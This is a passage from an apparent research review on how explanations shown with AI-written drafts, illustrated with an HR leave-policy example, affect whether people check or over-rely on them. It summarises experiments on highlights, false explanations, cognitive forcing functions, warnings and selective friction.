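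The result for combined explanations may apply more directly. Kim and colleagues also found that people accepted more wrong answers when they saw a justification with the links than when they saw the links alone. Designers therefore can't assume that combining two useful explanations will help more than using one.

A larger experiment suggests the opposite about examples. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, gave 274 people AI advice alone, with the features that had influenced it, with examples, or with both. None of the explanations improved reliance compared with advice alone. People who saw examples tended to rely more on wrong advice, even though the examples seemed to make the AI's predictions easier to interpret.

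Casolin and colleagues used "example" to mean a similar case shown with the AI's output for it, while Bao and colleagues used it to mean a rewrite of the text in question, with one rewrite for each possible answer. A pair of rewrites therefore always includes the alternative to the AI's prediction, whereas two similar cases can both support a wrong prediction.

Casolin and colleagues also describe earlier studies with conflicting results. One found that people strongly preferred examples, as long as the examples looked similar to the case in question. Another, in a clinical setting, found no significant difference between examples and features in how often people accepted advice. In a third, people were more accurate with examples, even though they said highlighted features were easier to use.

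### Why the rankings disagree

| Study | Task | Styles compared | Outcome | Best style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pafla and colleagues | Judge answers about a short text | Four kinds of highlight, three kinds of prose, no explanation | Accuracy | No significant difference |
| Pafla and colleagues | Same | Four kinds of highlight | Rated helpfulness | Human highlights and the highlighted answer |
| Pafla and colleagues | Same | Three kinds of prose | Trust | Copied text, compared with ChatGPT's explanations |
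| *Fact or Fiction?* | Detect false content from a retrieval system | Reasoning-based explanations, no explanation | Detection accuracy | Factual and analogical both beat no explanation |
| Łajewska and Balog | Choose the more trustworthy of two answers | Source attribution, factual grounding, information coverage | Choice of the better answer | No clear winner |
| Bao and colleagues | Identify the author of a post | Rationale, rewrites, both, neither | Appropriate reliance | Rewrites |
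| Casolin and colleagues | Make decisions with AI advice | Features, examples, both, neither | Reliance on right and wrong advice | None beat plain advice |

Some of the disagreement comes from which outcome is measured. Pafla and colleagues' study has three rows in the table because the style people found helpful, the style they trusted and the style with the highest accuracy were all different. If the researchers had measured only helpfulness, they would have recommended human highlights. A study that reports only accuracy can also miss a change in reliance, as the result for Bao and colleagues' rewrites shows.

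The AI's error rate can also affect which style does best. Half the answers were wrong in the experiments by Pafla and by Bao, so suspicious participants had an advantage. In Pafla's study, people who trusted the AI more judged fewer answers correctly (a correlation of −0.38). Anyone who accepted every answer would have scored 50%. If 95% of the answers had been right, the same person would have scored 95%, while a sceptic who caught every error but rejected one right answer in ten would have scored 90.5%. A style that does well in an experiment because it makes people suspicious could lower accuracy in a product that is usually right.

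The largest difference between the two studies may be what people could read without the explanation. Łajewska and Balog's participants had no sources in the first round, so an explanation that listed passages gave them new evidence. Pafla's participants had the whole text from the start, and those with no explanation did about as well as anyone. An explanation that only points to part of a text already on the screen adds less, especially when the text is short. Pafla and colleagues suggest that highlights might be more useful in longer texts, where they could show people where to start reading.

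The average HR document is about four times as long as Pafla's texts but still short, so the choice of style may make only a modest difference to the HR worker. The explanation's content, such as whether a highlight includes the word "parental", could matter more.

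## What happens when the explanation itself is wrong?

A model that writes a draft and a justification can get one right and the other wrong. In *Rationale-Aware Answer Verification by Pairwise Self-Evaluation* (2024), researchers had GPT-4 assess the reasoning behind models' correct answers, and it judged a large share of that reasoning invalid. The draft and the explanation can therefore combine in four ways. With the made-up policy, which grants 20 weeks for short-term disability and 26 weeks for parental leave, they might look like this:

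| Draft | Explanation | Careful user | Hurried user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound: "Up to 20 weeks" | Sound: "The policy sets a limit of 20 weeks for short-term disability leave" | Confirms the figure and sends it | Sends it |
| Sound: "Up to 20 weeks" | False: "The policy limits every type of leave to 20 weeks" | Sends the draft and ignores the explanation | Sends it and may remember the false rule |
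| False: "26 weeks within a one-year period" | Plausible: "The section on length of leave allows 26 weeks within a one-year period" | Finds the right rule and changes the figure to 20 | Sends it |
| False: "26 weeks within a one-year period" | Gives the error away: "The section allows 26 weeks of parental leave within a one-year period" | Changes the figure to 20 | Corrects it only if she reads the explanation and notices "parental" |

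The careful user compares every draft with the policy, so she sends the right figure in all four rows. The hurried user reads the draft and perhaps glances at the explanation, but the explanation changes her reply only in the last row. A false explanation can also contradict a correct draft. If the draft gives 20 weeks and the explanation gives 26, the hurried user might change the correct figure to 26.

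Most people probably fall somewhere between the two. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) summarises earlier research in which users rarely checked a model's output systematically and often trusted it instead of checking when they were short of time. A staff member with a long queue may therefore act more like the hurried user, even if she would prefer to read the policy.

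### Flawed reasoning beside a right answer

Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Reasoning*, tested how people respond to flaws in a model's displayed reasoning. They gave 68 people six short factual questions each, along with an AI's answers and reasoning. The reasoning was correct for three questions and deliberately flawed for the other three. It ended with a confident sentence, such as "I feel very certain about how I think about this question", a hesitant one, or neither. One group saw the reasoning with the answer, a second saw it after a short delay, and a third had to click a button to see it. Participants then accepted or rejected each answer.

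In the published example, the question is whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the answer is no in both versions. The flawed reasoning first places Miami in California, then on the Atlantic, and still reaches the right conclusion. The experiment therefore seems to have included only correct answers, so everyone who rejected one was relying on the AI too little.

| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in the decision (1–7) |
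|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning** | | | |
| Correct | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |
| **Last sentence** | | | |
| Confident | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| Neither | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Hesitant | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| **Presentation** | | | |
| With the answer | 89% | 3.92 | 5.66 |
| After a delay | 95% | 3.91 | 5.60 |
| On demand | 88% | 4.03 | 5.59 |

Flawed reasoning lowered acceptance by 8 percentage points, or about 16 of the 204 answers that contained it. Acceptance differed more, by 12 points, between reasoning that ended with a confident sentence and reasoning that ended with a hesitant one. That last sentence was uninformative, since the researchers had added both kinds to correct and flawed reasoning alike.

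How the reasoning was presented made no significant difference, but each group had only 22 or 23 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The paper also doesn't report how often people in the on-demand group opened the reasoning. The experiment had no condition without reasoning, so it can't support the claim Sun and colleagues make in their discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning did.

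Many participants probably knew that Miami isn't on the West Coast, which would help explain why they accepted so many answers despite the flaws. An HR worker is less likely to know how long each type of leave lasts. She might be less willing to accept a right answer after seeing a flaw, but she would also find flaws harder to recognise.

One participant wrote that they wouldn't trust an answer if they saw a mistake in one of the steps. This habit helps when the draft is false, and contradictions in Theta's justifications may have helped people reject wrong answers in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. But the habit also leads people to reject sound drafts. If the staff member finds a mistake in the explanation, she has good reason to open the policy, but she doesn't yet know whether the draft is wrong.

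### All four combinations, tested with birds

In *Imperfections of XAI* (2025), Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues had 136 people identify birds in 12 photographs. Participants first named the species without help, then saw an AI's prediction with an explanation and answered again. About half got written explanations, and the rest got pictures of similar birds. Each participant saw six correct predictions and six wrong ones, and in each set, three came with a correct explanation and three with an incorrect one.

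The researchers call an explanation "correct" if it fits the AI's prediction, so a "correct" explanation can support the wrong species. The plausible explanation for 26 weeks is the equivalent in the leave question. An "incorrect" explanation for a wrong prediction doesn't fit the species the AI named, and this mismatch might make people suspicious. However, it doesn't necessarily point them to the right bird, whereas a reader can see from the word "parental" what went wrong in the leave answer.

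Participants answered twice, so the team could calculate Schemmer and colleagues' ratios separately for each kind of explanation. For example, the staff member who answered 100 made-up questions about leave had a RAIR of 15/25, or 0.60. If 12 of those 25 answers had sound explanations and 13 had false ones, and she switched to the model's answer on nine of the 12 and six of the 13, her RAIR would be 0.75 with sound explanations and 0.46 with false ones. This difference can't be seen in the overall figure. The team also proposes a measure of how much incorrect explanations mislead people compared with correct ones, called "deception of reliance".

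Incorrect explanations affected both how much people relied on the AI and how accurate they were when using it. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), which reviews research on incorrect explanations, reports that they made people less accurate at classifying birds and that non-experts were affected most. An experienced birder can see that an explanation describes the wrong species, but a beginner lacks the knowledge to check it. An HR worker could get some of the birder's advantage from a policy shown on the screen if she reads it and compares the explanation with it.

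Spitzer and colleagues also examined cognitive style, meaning whether a person prefers information as text or as images. They expected people to have more trouble judging an explanation in the format that suited them less. Cognitive style did affect decisions, and the effect depended on the explanation's format. This finding is hard to apply to the leave reply, because a justification, a quotation and a highlighted sentence are all text. Cognitive style could matter more for a tool that uses charts to explain figures from a report.

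### Errors that readers suspect and errors that are really there

Readers can suspect errors in a sound explanation or miss errors in a false one. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) measured both. In the study, 29 participants watched a simulated rescue worker move through a grid of rooms and predicted its next move. They then read an explanation of its behaviour, marked anything that seemed false or illogical, and predicted again. Language models of the GPT-4 generation or older wrote some explanations, a human expert wrote others, and a template produced the rest. There was no source document, so a hallucination here was a false statement about the worker or its surroundings.

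Actual hallucinations had no significant effect on the predictions in any of the team's four comparisons between types of explanation, but suspected hallucinations did in one. In that comparison, the odds of a right prediction (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 0.18 times as high when people suspected an error. For someone with an 80% chance of being right, this would mean a drop to about 42%. The estimated odds were also lower in the other three comparisons, but those differences could have been due to chance.

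The researchers didn't control who suspected an error, so the result doesn't show that suspicion made the predictions worse. People who distrusted a good explanation might have ignored useful information in it, but they might instead have misunderstood the rescue worker, which could lead them both to see errors in the explanation and to predict badly.

The study had too few participants to support the paper's conclusion that people can't reliably detect hallucinations. The paper bases this conclusion on finding no significant relation between the errors participants marked and the real ones. The odds that someone marked an error were 1.62 times as high when the explanation contained one, but the 95% range, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.26 to 10. The data are therefore about as consistent with people noticing real errors fairly well as with people not noticing them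 at all.

Real hallucinations may also have had little effect because some false details don't matter for the decision. If the leave explanation cites section 4 of the policy when the rule is in section 3, the staff member might waste a minute, but the figure of 20 weeks is still right. A false statement about which types of leave the limit covers could do much more damage.

In interviews, some participants recognised that an explanation didn't match the rescue worker's strategy but liked it at least as much as a better one, because it could have been true of a different strategy. Staff might judge the invented line about the manager's approval just as favourably, since many companies have such a rule.

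### Real details that support the wrong conclusion

When a draft is wrong and its explanation is wrong but plausible, a user who can't check has little protection. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested people who couldn't check a model's answers. They were more likely to accept an answer when they saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterward, whether or not the answer was right. The HR worker can check, but an explanation that uses real words from the policy might convince her that she doesn't need to.

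An, Ng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Misleading*, studied explanations of this kind for scam messages. A classifier first identified each message as a likely scam, and a second method picked out the words that had most influenced it, such as those in an urgent request or a suspicious link. GPT-5.2 then wrote three types of explanation:

- some explained the risk without using those words
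- some used the words and explained why they were suspicious
- some used the words but played down the risk, for instance by describing a request as "routine account verification"

An and colleagues kept only scams that the classifier had identified correctly, so any reassuring explanation was misleading. They asked people to rate explanations of 18 messages. The misleading explanations that used real details averaged 3.66 for how well they seemed to rest on evidence, 3.14 for how well they supported the reasoning and 3.00 for helpfulness. The researchers call this a "grounding illusion", in which an explanation looks well supported even though it weakens a correct warning.

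The ratings are only partly evidence of an illusion. The explanations used real details from the messages, so people were right to rate them fairly high on evidence. The lower helpfulness ratings suggest some people noticed a problem. The ratings also don't show whether anyone would have clicked a link in the scam message.

The method is still a useful warning for document-based writing because it shows how a model can explain away the detail that should expose an error. Suppose the explanation for the 26-week draft reads, "The policy states this limit under parental leave, and the same limit applies to medical leave." The word "parental" would otherwise reveal the error, but the second half of the sentence gives the reader a reason to dismiss it. That half is invented, though the first half is accurate and a link to the rule would lead to a real sentence.

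This is harder to spot than a citation to an unrelated page, as in the pilot study by Sohn and colleagues. The HR worker would find the sentence the explanation described, and would learn that the two types of leave have different limits only if she read on to the 20-week rule. The two rules are next to each other in the made-up policy, but they could be pages apart in a longer document.

### Learning a false rule from a right answer

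A false explanation might also do harm when the draft is right. If the staff member reads that the policy limits every type of leave to 20 weeks, she can send a correct reply about disability leave but remember the wrong rule. She might later tell a new parent that parental leave lasts 20 weeks, which is six weeks too few.

The best evidence for this kind of harm comes from *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), a study in which 160 people classified pictures of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian, a task most people can't do well at first. After a short test, they worked through 12 pictures in four groups of 40. One group had no help, one saw an AI's classification, one saw the classification with a correct explanation, and one saw it with a false explanation. GPT-4o wrote the explanations. The AI's classification was always right, so any harm in the group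 with false explanations came from the explanations. Everyone then classified six new buildings without help and described each style in their own words.

The false explanations paired features visible in the picture with reasons that belonged to a different architectural style. A participant could therefore find the feature and still misunderstand what it meant.

False explanations made people less accurate while they had the AI's help. The AI always classified the pictures correctly, so each mistake was a case of underreliance, in which someone didn't follow correct advice. After the help ended, people who had seen false explanations were also worse at classifying new buildings and described the styles less accurately. A language model scored the descriptions, and its scores agreed well with those of two human raters. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes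 the result more convincing.

As in the HR task, participants in this experiment had a reference text they could use to check the explanations. It described the three styles, and they could click a button to read it. They also earned a small bonus for each correct answer. False explanations still did harm, though some people may never have opened the reference text.

Other features of the experiment make the harm harder to predict in an office. The session took about 15 minutes on average, so the final test came only minutes after the last explanation. Spitzer and colleagues cite psychological research in which misinformation kept affecting people after someone had corrected it, but their own results don't show that anyone still held the wrong ideas a day later. Participants also saw 12 false explanations in a row, while an HR tool would presumably mix them with many sound ones. A new employee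 learning the policies from the tool might be about as vulnerable as these participants, but someone who has handled leave requests for years already knows the rules and would be harder to mislead.

The usual measures of reliance would also miss this harm. When the staff member sends the 20-week draft, researchers would count that as appropriate reliance, and raters would give her answer full marks. The mistake would appear only in her later answer about parental leave, which she might write without an AI draft. To find it, researchers would have to test people again without the tool, as the architecture experiment did.

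### The combination that writing studies have left out

Researchers have rarely studied sound drafts with false explanations, even outside writing. Spitzer and colleagues sorted earlier experiments on AI advice by whether the advice and the explanation were correct. Some studies tested more than one combination:

| | Correct explanation | Incorrect explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice | 10 studies | 3 studies |
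| Incorrect advice | 11 studies | 4 studies |

The three studies of correct advice with incorrect explanations used a logic puzzle, a healthcare task and bird identification. The architecture experiment and the one by Sun and colleagues add two more tasks, but people did not write or edit a text from a document in either one.

The closest case in document-based writing is the experiment by Ashktorab and colleagues, where the highlights may often have unintentionally missed the answer. Some people therefore probably saw a sound draft next to a highlight on the wrong passage. But the team didn't vary whether the highlights were right, so the results can't show whether misleading highlights made people reject sound drafts or add irrelevant policy text to them.

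Almost all of this research also treats an explanation as either right or wrong. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* points out that earlier work doesn't establish what happens as explanations become gradually less correct. Justifications of drafts will often be partly correct. The justification that reveals the error and the one that hides it differ by little more than the words "of parental leave".

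The missing combination, a correct draft with a false explanation, could account for most false explanations as models improve. Suppose a company's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 950 are correct and 50 are not. If only 6% of the correct drafts come with a false explanation, that makes 57. Even if all 50 incorrect drafts had one too, most of the false explanations that staff read would accompany correct drafts.

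## Can an interface get people to check, and at what cost?

An HR worker who compares every draft with the policy can send the right figure even when the explanation beside the draft is false. It is hard to get her to do this when the queue is long and most drafts turn out to be fine. A designer can make the check easier, warn her about errors, or add a step she must complete before sending the reply.

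*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people decide whether to check an AI's output, even if they aren't aware of it, by weighing the effort against what they expect to gain. They rely on the AI when checking doesn't seem worth the effort. The same person may accept one suggestion without thinking and examine another closely. The paper points out, for example, that people rarely choose a suggested auto-reply for an important email to their boss. Such differences are harder to explain by mental shortcuts or misplaced trust, which other researchers had blamed for overreliance.

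### When a check is worth the effort

The paper gives no formula for this choice, but its account implies a rule. A user checks the draft if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

Here, *p* is her estimate of the chance that the draft is wrong, and *d* is the chance that a check would find the error. *L* is the loss she avoids by finding it, and *C* is the cost of checking.

Suppose the HR worker thinks that one draft in ten is wrong. Reading the policy takes her three minutes and reveals an error 80% of the time, and a wrong reply takes an hour to put right. A check then saves 0.10 × 0.80 × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, which is more than the three minutes it takes. An explanation can change any of the first three numbers in the table below, all of which are invented:

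| Shown with the draft | Believed chance of error | Chance of finding it | Minutes to check | Minutes saved on average | Worth checking? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 3 | 4.8 | Yes |
| A link to the right rule | 10% | 95% | 0.5 | 5.7 | Yes |
| A fluent justification | 4% | 80% | 3 | 1.9 | No |
| A link to the rule on parental leave | 4% | 50% | 0.5 | 1.2 | Yes |

The link to the right rule makes the check quicker and more likely to succeed. The justification makes the draft seem safer without improving it, so she stops checking. This would fit Kim and colleagues' finding that justifications made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. In the last row, she does check, but misses the word "parental" half the time.

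The loss also depends on whose time she counts. If 40 of the 60 minutes are the employee's and she considers only her own 20, a check without any explanation saves her 1.6 minutes on average but takes her three. It would be sensible for her to skip the check, even though that would be bad for the company.

### Mazes that people could check at a glance

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people. Participants decided which of four exits led out of a maze, after a simulated AI suggested an exit. The AI was right 80% of the time. In some conditions, the interface also drew the AI's path through the maze, and this path went through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

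Without the path, people accepted more wrong suggestions in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Adding the path made no clear difference in small or medium-sized mazes. It reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, presumably because it saved people the most work there.

The format of the explanation mattered too. When the interface gave the path as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", people accepted wrong suggestions about as often as they did with no explanation. When the interface drew the path and turned it blue from the point where it crossed a wall, nobody accepted a wrong suggestion, though only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. In the last experiment, people could give up part of a 100-credit reward to see an explanation. They gave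 up about 19 more credits for a drawn path than for written directions.

These results support the account, but it is hard to prove wrong. The researchers predicted that the drawn path would also help in medium-sized mazes. When it didn't, they suggested that those mazes might not have been hard enough. Almost any result could fit the account if researchers estimate the effort after seeing what people did. The last experiment partly addresses this problem because it measured how much people valued an explanation separately from how many errors they accepted.

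Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations were also perfect, in that every error left a visible mark. In the 26-week reply, the only sign of the error is the word "parental" in the policy, which the reader has to notice. The researchers also say it is unclear how far their results apply to generated text, which often has no single right answer.

If the account does apply, a 555-word policy is more like a small maze, because reading the whole document isn't much harder than checking an explanation. A precise link should help more in a 60-page benefits handbook.

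### The first cognitive forcing functions for AI advice

A designer can make it harder to accept the AI's output without thinking, instead of making it easier to check. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, took this idea from medicine, where checklists and pauses before a diagnosis serve the same purpose. In their experiment, 199 crowdworkers looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a lower-carbohydrate one of similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

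Two of the designs showed the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The other three were cognitive forcing functions:

- on demand: participants saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button
- update: they made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer
- wait: they saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the suggestion appeared

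The results for picking the ingredient to replace were as follows:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion | Forcing functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All questions** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Questions where the AI was wrong** | | | |
| Picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI | – | 64% | 48% |
| Made a different mistake | – | 27% | 26% |

The forcing functions reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people were still much worse at spotting the right ingredient than those who had no AI to mislead them. On the full decision, which included choosing a good replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, a drop that could be due to chance. The three forcing functions didn't differ significantly from one another.

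Overall accuracy hardly changed, because people seem to have done better when the AI was wrong but worse when it was right. The AI was right on three quarters of the questions, and the published averages imply that people picked the right ingredient on about 67% of those with a forcing function and 72% without one. This is a rough calculation, but Vasconcelos and colleagues also say that forcing functions reduced reliance on correct suggestions in this experiment.

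#### Whether people dislike the designs that work

Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the evidence for this trade-off is mixed. Participants found the forcing functions more complex, but they didn't find the task more difficult. Average trust was 3.72 out of 5 with forcing functions and 3.91 without, and willingness to use the system frequently was 3.62 with them and 3.78 without. Neither difference was significant.

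The stronger evidence is a correlation between trusting or liking a design less and doing better when the AI was wrong. Unpleasant designs might make people think, or people might have liked a design less because they caught the AI's mistakes while using it.

The researchers also asked whether forcing functions help some people more than others. They split participants by need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. Among people who scored high, overreliance on the wrong ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among those who scored low, it fell from 50% to 37%, but that drop wasn't statistically significant.

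The paper concludes that forcing functions mainly benefit people who already enjoy thinking, and could widen the gap between them and people who enjoy it less. But the share who picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong rose by similar amounts in both groups (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). The gains differed more for the full decision, at nine points and three. A significant result in only one group doesn't establish that the two groups responded differently.

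### Answering first, and explanations with gaps

Asking people to answer first has helped in other experiments on decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) summarises one experiment in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often, and another in which answering first improved the joint performance of people and AI. Answering first may be less effective in a writing task. None of the three aids that Ashktorab and colleagues tested on HR replies clearly helped, and some people who had written their own answer combined it with the wrong draft.

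A gentler approach is to leave out part of the explanation so the user has to work out the rest. De Jong and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, tested partial explanations with 264 people who looked for shortest paths and 210 who corrected short texts. In both tasks, partial explanations reduced overreliance on wrong suggestions. Task difficulty and people's need for cognition (how much they enjoy effortful thinking) also affected how much they relied on the AI.

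Text correction is closer to the HR task than mazes or meals are, but a reader can often spot a spelling mistake without a source. For the leave reply, a partial explanation might say "See the section on length of leave" without quoting a rule. The HR worker would then find both rules in the section and have to choose between them. A full explanation that quoted only the rule on parental leave would have given her the wrong rule. However, the partial explanation would save less reading time than the full one, and a worker in a hurry could still ignore it.

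The AI could also respond to the user's thinking instead of offering a finished answer. In *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI*, Zhang and Reicherts (2025) note that drafting tools and AI advice on decisions share a design in which the system proposes a complete solution and the user accepts, rejects or edits it. A related study, *AI help me think but for myself*, compared that design with one where people first gave their own reasons for an investment decision and the AI built on them. The second design led to slightly better outcomes and fitted better with people's own thinking, but the ready-made recommendations took less mental effort and gave people more new ideas.

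An HR tool of this kind might wait for the worker to write "20 weeks, I think" and then show her the rule that supports it. This could work well for someone who knows the policies, but a new HR employee may not know enough to suggest an answer.

### Warnings

The easiest intervention is a standing notice that the AI can make mistakes. In terms of the rule, the notice makes people think an error is more likely but doesn't change how much effort checking takes.

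*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) tested a warning modelled on the one in ChatGPT at the time. GPT-3.5 answered each general question truthfully, with a subtle falsehood, and with an obvious one. For example, its three answers for the colour of the sun viewed from space were white, a pale violet and a brilliant neon green. The 419 participants each rated 18 answers, six of them truthful, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half saw the warning with every answer.

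| Answer | Rated accuracy without a warning | Rated accuracy with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtle falsehood | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Obvious falsehood | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning made people more sceptical of false answers and had no significant effect on how they rated truthful ones. This is better than making people suspicious of every answer, but the effect was small. The warning helped least with subtle falsehoods, which most resemble the 26-week reply, and people who saw it still rated them above the midpoint of the scale. The participants had no document to check, so the experiment did not test whether a warning makes people open a source.

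Two thirds of the answers were false, so participants could see that the warning was justified. An HR worker who sees the same warning above hundreds of accurate drafts would have good reason to stop reading it.

A warning about a particular answer should carry more information. In Villavicencio and colleagues' 2026 experiment with medical questions, people who saw the AI's uncertainty about the whole answer ended up less confident in their own final answers. But lower confidence helps only if it leads people to check or correct something. People who saw scores for each step of the reasoning also became less confident, but they checked fewer outside sources and said they relied on the AI more.

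### Extra steps only where the support looks weak

Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only in the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision. The system would have to predict those cases, for example from the AI's uncertainty and information about the user. They didn't build such a system, but the idea, often called selective friction, addresses the main objection to forcing functions, that they slow people down even when the draft is sound.

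To see what it could save, suppose a company's model writes 1,000 drafts, of which 100 are wrong. A detector flags 75 of the wrong drafts and 90 of the 900 correct ones. As before, reading the policy takes three minutes and reveals 80% of the errors.

| What staff check | Drafts checked | Hours spent | Errors found | Errors sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Flagged drafts only | 165 | 8.25 | 60 | 40 |
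| Every draft | 1,000 | 50 | 80 | 20 |

Checking only the flagged drafts finds three quarters as many errors as checking every draft, in about a sixth of the time. Checking the other 835 drafts would take almost 42 more hours and find 20 more errors, or about one every two hours. That isn't worth it if a wrong reply takes an hour to correct, but it could be if an employee might plan her finances around wrong information about her leave.

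The calculation assumes the detector can recognise weak support. A trigger based on similarity would probably let the 26-week draft through, while an entailment model would be more likely to stop it. The errors a detector misses may also be harder for people to find, so checking the remaining drafts could reveal fewer than 20 errors.

The kind of step also matters. A 30-second delay gives the HR worker time to think, but she could use it for another message. Requiring her to select the policy sentence that supports the draft before she can send it would be more useful. She would find no such sentence for the invented approval. In the case of the 26 weeks, the system could also require her to enter the type of leave the selected rule covers, which she could hardly do without reading the word "parental".

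In a pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, people opened the source far more often when the answer began with "I'm not sure". This is the closest test of a selective prompt so far in the evidence on citations, but it had only six participants and no required step, so it can't show how well selective friction would work in an office.

### What happens after the novelty wears off

An extra step may lose its effect as people get used to it. Participants in the experiment with meals took 15 minutes on average, while an HR worker might use a drafting tool every day for years. In a thesis based partly on experiments with simple decisions, Zhang found that people were especially likely to rely too much on the AI when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly.

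Under the rule, one possible reason is that each correct draft lowers people's estimate of the chance of error, until a check no longer seems worth three minutes. This is reasonable if the model is equally reliable on every question. But if it does well on common questions and badly on unusual ones, a run of correct replies about holidays is weak evidence that the next reply, on disability leave, will be correct.

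People might also rely on the AI more once the extra step is gone. Ashktorab and colleagues suspected this happened in their write-first group, though their data don't establish it. The possibility matters for selective friction, which skips the step for most drafts. An HR worker could start to assume that a draft without the step is fine to send.

### When checking cancels the time saved

A manager could object that checking every draft uses up the time the company bought the drafting tool to save. There is some evidence for this, since the eye surgeons who edited AI drafts took about as long to edit as to write from scratch.

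Whether the objection holds depends on the method of checking and on how often the drafts are wrong. Suppose that writing a reply without AI takes five minutes, three to read the policy and two to write, and that people working this way are wrong 2% of the time. Reading a draft takes half a minute, and a wrong reply again costs an hour. Reading the whole policy reveals 80% of the errors in drafts, and following a link to the right rule reveals 95%. The table adds the average cost of the remaining errors to the time spent on each reply, ignoring the time it takes to correct a draft:

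| Procedure | Minutes spent | Total if 10% of drafts are wrong | Total if 1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write without a draft | 5 | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Read the draft and send it | 0.5 | 6.5 | 1.1 |
| Compare the draft with the whole policy | 3.5 | 4.7 | 3.6 |
| Follow a link to the right rule | 1 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Write an answer first, then compare the whole policy | 5.5 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

If one draft in ten is wrong, sending drafts unchecked looks ten times as fast as writing by hand, but the errors take up more time than the tool saves. If only one in a hundred is wrong, the manager is right that reading the whole policy every time takes more time than it saves.

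Having the worker write her own reply before she sees the AI draft can't save working time at either error rate, because she has already done the whole job. It might still make sense for training new staff or for replies where a mistake would be serious.

The link does best in both columns, but only because it leads to the right rule. If it led to the wrong one and revealed only half the errors, the total when 10% of drafts are wrong would rise from 1.3 to 4.0 minutes. That is still less than the 4.7 minutes for reading the whole policy, so a company that counted only this time would choose the faulty link. If each wrong reply took up ten hours instead of one, reading the whole policy would have the lower total, at 15.5 minutes compared with 31 for the faulty link.
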